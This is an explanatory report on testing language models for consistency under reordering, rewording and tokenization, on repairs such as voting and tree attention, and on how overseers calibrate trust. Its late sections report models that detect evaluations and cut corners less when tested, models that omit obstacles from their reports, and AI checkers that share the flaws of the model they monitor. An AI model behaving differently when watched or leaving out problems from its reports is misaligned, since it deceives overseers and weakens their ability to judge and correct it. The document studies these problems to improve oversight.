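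The experiments ran a model 16 times, either always on the original prompt or once on each of 16 rewritten versions, and took the most common answer. When Qwen2.5-7B had to count the lines in 24-node graphs, it got 81% right with the original prompt and 92% with the rewritten versions. On a puzzle about which of 11 people is tallest, the scores were 79% and 99%. Across 98 combinations of model, graph task and graph size, rewriting was significantly better in 24 and significantly worse in three. Chance alone would produce two or three significant losses, but far fewer than 24 gains.

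In the counting task, the model got only 38% of randomly rewritten graphs right, and only 6% of the graphs right in all 16 versions, but the vote was still right 92% of the time. This is possible because wrong counts can scatter over many numbers while the right count keeps recurring.

### When a vote makes the model consistently wrong

Voting does harm when the wrong answers agree. Suppose a chess position without pawns is a draw, and a model calls it a draw in one orientation and a win in the other three. A majority vote over the four orientations returns "win" whichever way the board is turned. Before the repair, the model was right in one of the four orientations, and a symmetry test showed that it had made an error. After the repair, it passes the test even though it is wrong in all four.

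The average score can hide this. Suppose a model answers four versions of each of 100 yes-or-no questions. It gets 60 questions right in all four versions, 20 in three and 20 in only one, so its average accuracy is 60 + 15 + 5 = 80%. After a majority vote across the versions, it gets 80 questions right in all four and 20 wrong in all four. The flip rate has fallen from 40% to zero and worst-case accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, but average accuracy is still 80%.

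Averaging probabilities can sometimes recover the right answer when a vote cannot. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a compressed model was asked what would be most useful during a power failure. It always chose the option listed first, so over four rotations each option got one vote. But its average probability for "flashlights and extra batteries" was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the next option. Averaging cancelled out the preference for first place and left a weaker preference for the right answer.

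No form of averaging removes an error that affects the whole orbit. Tahmasebi and Weber found such an error when they asked models whether small graphs contained a loop. On graphs without a loop, the answer was wrongly "yes" 48% of the time for a single run and 62% of the time when answers were combined over the orbit.

Ok and colleagues measured the same effect on multiple-choice questions by combining each order of the options with its reverse. With this change, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions given the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these newly stable errors, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice. A tester who reports a lower flip rate after a repair should therefore also report how many questions the model now consistently gets wrong.

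### Eight repairs for option order

Small inconsistencies matter more when a system makes many decisions in a row. Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, which choose quickly among listed options, on 190 web-browsing tasks with at least five steps. At the first step, the most robust model's worst-case success rate was 88.8% of its average. By the fifth step it was 53.8%, close to the 55% that five independent steps would give (0.888⁵). By the tenth, even the most stable model had taken different paths under two orderings 46.6% of the time.

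These figures mean that the course of a long task can depend on the arbitrary order in which a program lists the options. Users don't normally meet the worst ordering at every step, so the figures don't show that ordering ruins half of all tasks.

Liu and colleagues compared eight repairs by applying them to the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and testing it on seven datasets. The table shows the main results, including the median time for a question with 151 options.

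| Repair | Average accuracy | Fall from average to worst case (points) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 41 |
| Correct for the model's favourite positions | 67.9% | 12.5 | not given |
| Train four times over on new orders | 67.7% | 9.5 | not given |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 268 |
| Shortlist options, then average over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 |
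| Encode each option separately | 60.5% | 0 | 170 |
| Tree attention without retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 44 |
| Tree attention with training | 67.9% | 0 | 44 |

The correction for favourite positions estimates how much a model prefers each place in the list and removes that preference from every answer. It failed here, probably because most of the sensitivity to position varied from question to question. This fits Ok and colleagues' finding that such a correction narrows the accuracy gap between positions but barely changes the flip rate.

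A control shows that training on new orders helped, although its effect looks negligible in the table. Training four times over on the same orders increased the fall to 14.2 points. New orders therefore prevented about a third of the sensitivity that the same amount of training on repeated orders would have left. Repeating the same orders also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 59.5% to 57.1%.

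*Tree attention* builds the symmetry into the model. Normally, the model processes each option using everything before it, including earlier options. With tree attention, the model processes each option using the question but not the other options, and gives every option the same starting position. It therefore computes the same numbers for an option wherever it appears in the list. Only the final step, which chooses the answer, uses all the options together. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had applied this idea to ordinary language models in 2024 as *set-based prompting*, which removed order effects without retraining and with little change in accuracy.

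Encoding the options without the question also guarantees invariance, but it removes information the model needs. On questions that asked which option was *not* true, accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unrepaired model. The right amount of isolation depends on the task. Even tree attention could cause errors on an option such as "both of the above", whose meaning depends on other options.

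Invariance is also only one reason to choose a model. A 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention scored 74.3% in every order. d3-mini, a slightly larger model without tree attention, scored 78.9% on average and 72.7% in the worst case. d3-mini is the better choice for someone who wants the most correct answers, but perhaps not for someone who must be able to justify each decision.

### Rewriting to a canonical form

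A program can sort multiple-choice options alphabetically before passing them to the model. The model then receives the same text whatever order the user chose, so its answer cannot depend on that order. Leela's input format does much the same for colour by presenting every position from the perspective of the player to move.

Converting every input to a canonical form, such as by listing the options alphabetically, takes little extra work, but any weakness on that form then affects every input. A model that favours the first option will now favour options whose names come early in the alphabet. If the options are "ibuprofen" and "paracetamol", using the American name "acetaminophen" for the latter moves it to first place. The model's answer now depends on how the options are named instead of the order in which they were given, and a test that only reorders the options would miss this.

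Ordinary language has no agreed canonical form. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite each forecasting question in a standard way before answering. This did not reduce strong disagreements between its answers to paraphrases of the same question (14.4% of questions, compared with 12.5% before), partly because the model did not always produce the same wording.

### What training has repaired elsewhere

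Training on transformed examples can fully repair an asymmetry on a narrow task. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a tiny model to count the lines in graphs written in one standard format. It was perfect in that format but only 85% accurate when they rewrote the graphs at random. The same model trained on random rewritings gave consistent answers, and averaging its answers over different versions of a graph added nothing.

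The results for large language models are less clear. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English science questions, using up to 30 copies of each with different token splits, and then tested it in many languages. The table shows average accuracy across languages.

| Training | Canonical splits | Random splits | Character-level splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 copies, all with the canonical split | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
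| 30 copies, with varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

The benefit carried over from English to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi describe the training as an effective way to reduce sensitivity to tokenization, but accuracy on canonical splits rose too, and the loss under random splits barely changed, from 6.5 points before training to 7.0 after it. Most of the gain also appeared when all 30 copies used the canonical split, so the variety of splits accounts for only about one of the three points gained on random splits.

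*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* compared four methods for improving consistency across languages on three models. The most reliable method trains a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language, without telling it which answer is right. When training covered all the languages together, consistency rose by 7 to 20 points on every model and set of questions, and accuracy rose by 1 to 20 points.

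A method that treats the English answer as correct whenever languages disagree was much less dependable. It raised one model's accuracy by 18 points on a set of facts but lowered it by 13 points on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

The clearest warning came from a method that adjusts a model's activations while it runs. The researchers fitted the adjustment on one set of questions and tested it on another. After the adjustment, one model chose the same letter nearly every time. Its consistency rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

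Stronger consistency could also suppress differences that ought to exist, such as in advice on tipping. The study found no general loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about local customs after training. But when models wrote their own answers, accuracy sometimes fell in languages other than English, by up to 4.3 points.

### Does fixing one symmetry fix others?

Tests on GPT-4 in 2023 were an early warning that reducing one kind of inconsistency may not reduce others, though the model is now long out of date. Fluri and colleagues told it to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The share of questions where the two probabilities clearly failed to add up to one fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share with strong disagreement between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

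The rise is five questions out of 104, which could easily be chance. Even if no question had improved, the p-value would be about 0.06. GPT-3.5's count also rose, though, from 32 questions to 43. The experiment shows at least that the improvement on negation did not lead to an improvement on paraphrases.

The follow-up study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It prompted GPT-4o-mini for related forecasts and adjusted them to satisfy a chosen rule. This made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, and adjusting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But adjusting for one rule did not reliably improve consistency on the others or make the forecasts more accurate.

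More recent work suggests transfer depends on how much the new test differs from the training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models on some prompt formats and tested them on other formats for the same task. Training on more formats mostly improved both accuracy and agreement on the held-out formats.

Transfer to new tasks is weaker. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four small models on 48 datasets with several wordings of each task, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Training on varied wordings helped. When each training step used a single wording, Llama3.2-1B's score with the worst wording rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with every method, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained at 40–57% of performance. Some of that gap may come from wordings that are harder to follow.

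Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested a method that penalises a model for giving different probabilities to two wordings of one question. On new questions from the training tasks, this method produced the closest agreement between wordings for both Llama models. On unfamiliar tasks the advantage disappeared, and for the smaller Llama the method did worse than every other method that trained on several wordings. The training had reduced the difference on familiar tasks without teaching the model to ignore wording in general.

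The same limit showed up in the comparison of language-consistency methods. Training on fill-in-the-blank facts hardly changed consistency on multiple-choice questions, while training on other multiple-choice questions raised it by 4 to 7 points. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist misleading context. Protection against one kind of misleading context sometimes extended to another, but some methods made models more vulnerable.

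### Holding transformations back

Failing a symmetry test may reveal a wider weakness in a model, but the test loses much of its value once developers train on it, because a pass may then mean only that the model has learned the test. In the forecasting study, more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, yet forcing a model to satisfy a rule did not reliably improve its accuracy.

Before starting a repair, developers should set aside whole types of transformation for testing, rather than random examples. Suppose a model makes more mistakes when variables have garbled names. If the developers train it on garbled names and test it on other garbled names, it may pass only because it has got used to them. A better test would use misleading names or look-alike characters, which were left out of training. If those still cause errors, the model has not learned to ignore names.

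The same reasoning applies to other repairs. If a model's answers were averaged over rotations of the options, a tester can reverse their order. If the model was trained on English and French, the tester can try Hindi, and if it was trained on lettered options, the tester can ask for written answers. A model with tree attention will pass every test of option order by design, so useful tests change something else, such as the wording of the options.

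When a model can recall a fact in only one direction, developers can add the reversed sentence to its training data. The model may then answer correctly in both directions while still storing each one separately. Developers can test whether the underlying problem remains by teaching the model a new fact in one order only and asking for it in the other.

If developers look at the results of held-back tests, adjust the repair and try again, they have started to fit the model to those tests too. They need a final set that they use only once. That set needs an answer key wherever one exists, so that they can tell a model that has become reliable from one that repeats the same mistake.

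## Deciding how far to trust a model that is unevenly reliable

No set of tests finds every weakness, so even after a model is repaired, someone has to decide which of its answers to use unchecked. This *overseer* may be a doctor, a manager or another AI system, and usually has only a small sample of answers to judge from.

The typical mistake is to run a sensible check on a model and then draw the conclusion one would draw about a person. Suppose a hospital manager gives a model 20 carefully worded questions about drug doses, and it answers them well. If a pharmacist had done as well, the manager could assume that she would also cope with a hurried note full of abbreviations, because she would use the same knowledge. The manager assumes the same about the model and lets the wards use it for such notes. If the model handles them badly, the staff may not notice for a long time, because its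 wrong answers will read as smoothly as its right ones.

People constantly infer one skill from another when they judge each other. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. We might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too. The guess is usually sound because related skills tend to go together in people. They go together less reliably in a model that can name a celebrity's mother but, given the mother's name, can't name her famous child.

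### A spot check that misses most of the errors

Suppose 70% of a company's requests to a model come in a familiar form, and 30% come in another form that the model handles less well. The overseer checks only the answers to requests in the familiar form.

| | Accuracy | Right answers per 1,000 requests | Errors per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form (700 requests) | 95% | 665 | 35 |
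| Other form (300 requests) | 70% | 210 | 90 |
| All requests | 87.5% | 875 | 125 |

The checks show 95% accuracy, so the overseer expects 50 errors per 1,000 answers. The model makes 125, two and a half times as many, and 90 of them are in the form that nobody checked.

Checking more answers in the familiar form only makes the overseer more certain of the 95% accuracy estimate. A random sample of 200 answers from real use would contain about 25 errors, which is 87.5% accuracy. The margin of error would be about 4.6 percentage points, small enough to rule out 95%.

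The difference can decide whether the model is worth using. Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the model breaks even at 90% accuracy. Counting one unit for each right answer, the overseer expects a gain of 950 − 9 × 50 = 500 units per 1,000 requests, but the actual result is 875 − 9 × 125 = −250. If the company used the model only for the familiar form, it would gain 665 − 9 × 35 = 350.

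### How people predict a model's success

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

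For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. BERT, a small early language model trained on the survey, ranked a pair that changed people's minds above one that did not 81% of the time. A simpler prediction, based only on whether the first answer was right, did so 60% of the time.

Some of these generalisations failed on nearly identical questions. One puzzle described three people who swap positions in a football match and asked where one of them ended up. Llama-2-70B solved it. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it would solve a similar puzzle with different starting positions, but it got that puzzle wrong.

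Vafa and colleagues also prove that a more capable model can do worse once people choose what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only arithmetic questions, so the answers they get are all correct. Users of the second see it succeed at multivariable calculus and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask the same number of questions about each, a third of the answers are wrong.

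Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing people's expectations with the answers of eight models. Expectations fitted GPT-4 best (0.569 out of 1) for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but fitted it worst (0.379) for a user who insists on 99% confidence. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

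The evidence for that ranking is thin. The best model scored only 0.392 at the 99% level, each score rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations are BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The evidence looks firmer that people's expectations were a poor guide to the failures of both large and small models. At the 99% level, the score mostly measures how much people doubt that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. All eight scores imply that people would give a model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right.

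### Errors on easy questions

People could still oversee a model safely if it failed only on hard questions, where they expect mistakes. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested the models on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. They worded each question in 15 ways, and volunteers helped set its difficulty.

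The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but they also made mistakes on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The only safe area was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Later models also avoided fewer questions, and they gave plausible wrong answers where early models had often produced text that was plainly not an answer.

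Other volunteers then judged whether the models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. The only tasks where both the models and the volunteers made few mistakes were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is "not the solution". But the anagrams suggest that supervision can still work where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, since anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, however hard it was to solve.

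### What a confident explanation adds

Most users judge an answer partly by its explanation. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities, normally hidden from users, that the models assigned to their answers.

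The models' probabilities ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed 59–60%, not much better than guessing (50%). Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Most of these people were not experts, and many of the questions were hard for the models, which answered only 50–63% correctly. A specialist checking routine answers might do better.

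Explanations that began with words such as "I am not sure" made people more doubtful. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that used this wording only when the model gave its answer a low probability, people judged more accurately which answers to doubt, but their own final answers did not become more accurate. They lacked the knowledge to correct the doubtful answers, so the warning would help most if they could pass those cases to a specialist. An overseer should also test the warnings separately on each form of input, since a model may be as confident on a form it handles badly as on one it handles well.

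Newer models have replaced all those in the three studies, so the reported error rates are out of date. People may also judge models differently now, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommended repeating their survey. But newer research still finds gaps that a user would not expect. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a model may fail to acknowledge that a user holds a false belief. This would surprise someone who has seen a model correct many false statements, because a person who can spot a false statement can also recognise that someone else believes it.

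### One score, several abilities

Overall benchmark scores can lead to the same mistake. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie for first place. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although a buyer who saw only the index would have thought the two models interchangeable.

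A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found that the two companies' previous models both scored 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, OpenAI's new model was no better at this work than its old one. The new model had gained five points on another overall index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

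Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models perform differently on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmark designers often aim to compare models with earlier models rather than with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmark, as a school may teach to an exam.

Separate scores for each subject are more useful than one overall score. Lee divides Epoch's index this way in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Fable 5.2 leads overall, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in robotics and in building 3D scenes.

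Subject scores are reliable only if each subject has enough questions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks but call it bad at software engineering. The tasks cover 11 fields, with an average of about 19 per field. If each task were graded pass or fail, a score of 50% in one field would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

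How a test is run can affect a model's score as much as what it tests. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

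Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*, but only 70.3% in the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2's listed score is 97.7%, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for the standard setup. Which model is better at these games therefore depends on the setup.

Both setups use the same games, but in one the model has less information about its earlier reasoning, so this contrast is not a strict symmetry test. A person who forgot everything but their notes after each move would also play worse. A buyer should look at the score from the setup that most resembles the product they will use.

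### Dismissing a capable model

An overseer can also trust a model too little. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI preserved that reasoning, the model beat Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.2%. An overseer who saw only the official score could easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not learn new games.

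People seem to react more to failures than to successes. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, the predicted chance that people would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This may be rational, because someone who expects a model to succeed learns more from a failure than from another success.

How a failure was found also affects how much it shows about a model's reliability. A model that errs on one question in 1,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 attempts, so someone who tries that many questions and publishes a mistake they found has shown very little about the model's usual accuracy. One mistake in ten randomly chosen requests from real use is much stronger evidence, because a model that errs once in 1,000 questions would make a mistake in a sample of ten only about 1% of the time. Leela gives a few chess boards very different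 scores when they are rotated, yet it still plays far better than any human.

An overseer who sees an odd failure should run the same input again, try several similar ones, and estimate what share of real use such inputs make up. In the company example, mistakes on the less familiar form are a good reason to stop using the model for that form. Abandoning the model altogether would give up the gain of 350 units on the other 700 requests.

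### When the overseer is another AI model

People cannot read every answer, so companies often use a second model to check the first. This works poorly if both models have the same weakness. Suppose the company's checking model catches 90% of errors in the familiar form but only 40% in the other form. Of the 125 errors per 1,000 answers, it would miss about 4 in the familiar form and 54 in the other, or 58 in all.

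If the company tested both models only on the familiar form, it would expect 50 errors and assume the checker catches 90% of them, leaving five. The real number of uncaught errors is more than eleven times as high, because the company would overestimate both the model and the checker, and the two overestimates compound.

Two recent findings suggest that models from different companies share errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy overall, but different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause but could not confirm this. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* examined tasks that required AI agents to apply company policies. When models from two laboratories both failed a task, they made at least one identical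 error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%.

Toloka sells AI evaluations, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. Identical errors may also point to a fault in the benchmark. If a policy is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, two good models may well give the same "wrong" answer. Someone should read a sample of the shared errors before attributing them to the models.

AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position, which a tester can expose by swapping the order of the answers. To expose a weakness that the judge shares with the model it checks, the tester needs to give both models every version of each question and count how often the judge approves a wrong answer.

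One possible remedy is to give the checker a different version of the input. If the first model answered a question in Persian, the checker could receive an English translation, provided the translation is good. A better remedy, where it exists, is a checker that works in a different way altogether, such as a calculator, a program's own tests or an endgame tablebase.

### When a strange input reveals the test

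Few users rotate a chessboard or name a variable `qzxwvtnp`, so a model that receives such an input may treat it as a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

On a question with one right answer, recognising the test may only make a model more careful. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of conduct, such as whether a model writes equally secure code for every customer. Suppose a model cuts corners on 10% of ordinary tasks but only 2% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 20% of the ordinary-looking versions and 80% of the strange ones. The test would find corner-cutting in 8.4% of the ordinary-looking versions and 3.6% of the strange ones. The tester might conclude that the transformation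 improves the model's conduct, when it only makes the test easier to recognise. Both figures would also be lower than the 10% that users experience.

Testers can reduce this problem by starting from real requests and making changes that real users might make, such as typing errors, another language or a different order of facts. They can also include a control that is equally strange but changes something else. If they can read the model's reasoning, they should count how often it mentions being tested in each version. A low count is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

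### Rules for relying on a model

1. Take the checks from real use. Draw requests at random, including the badly written ones. If an important form is rare, check extra examples of it and then weight the results by each form's share of use. In the company's case, a random sample of 200 would include about 60 requests in the weaker form, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Checking 100 of each form would reduce that margin to 9.
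2. Report the worst group's accuracy and size beside the average. Measure that group again on new examples. Even if a model is 90% accurate on all of ten groups with 20 examples each, there is a 76% chance that at least one group will score 80% or less.
3. Set the required accuracy before looking at the results. If an error costs *k* times as much as a right answer gains, the model must be right more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time. Remember that a clean record on *n* checks still allows an error rate of about 3/*n*, and tells you only about the forms in the sample.
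4. Match reliance to the forms tested. Write down which forms the model may handle alone, which need a person's review and which it should not handle. A new language, file type or style of request starts in the review group, however well the model does on the others.
5. Do not count on the model to report its own difficulties. In two of the tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An ordinary program can detect the language or format of a request and send untested kinds to a person.
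6. Run important checks more than once. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) gave twelve models three runs each. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed it completely on another run.
7. Repeat the checks when the model, its setup or its users change. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent at first matched paid professionals on 2.5% of real freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. A decision not to rely on a model for some task can go out of date as quickly as a decision to rely on it.
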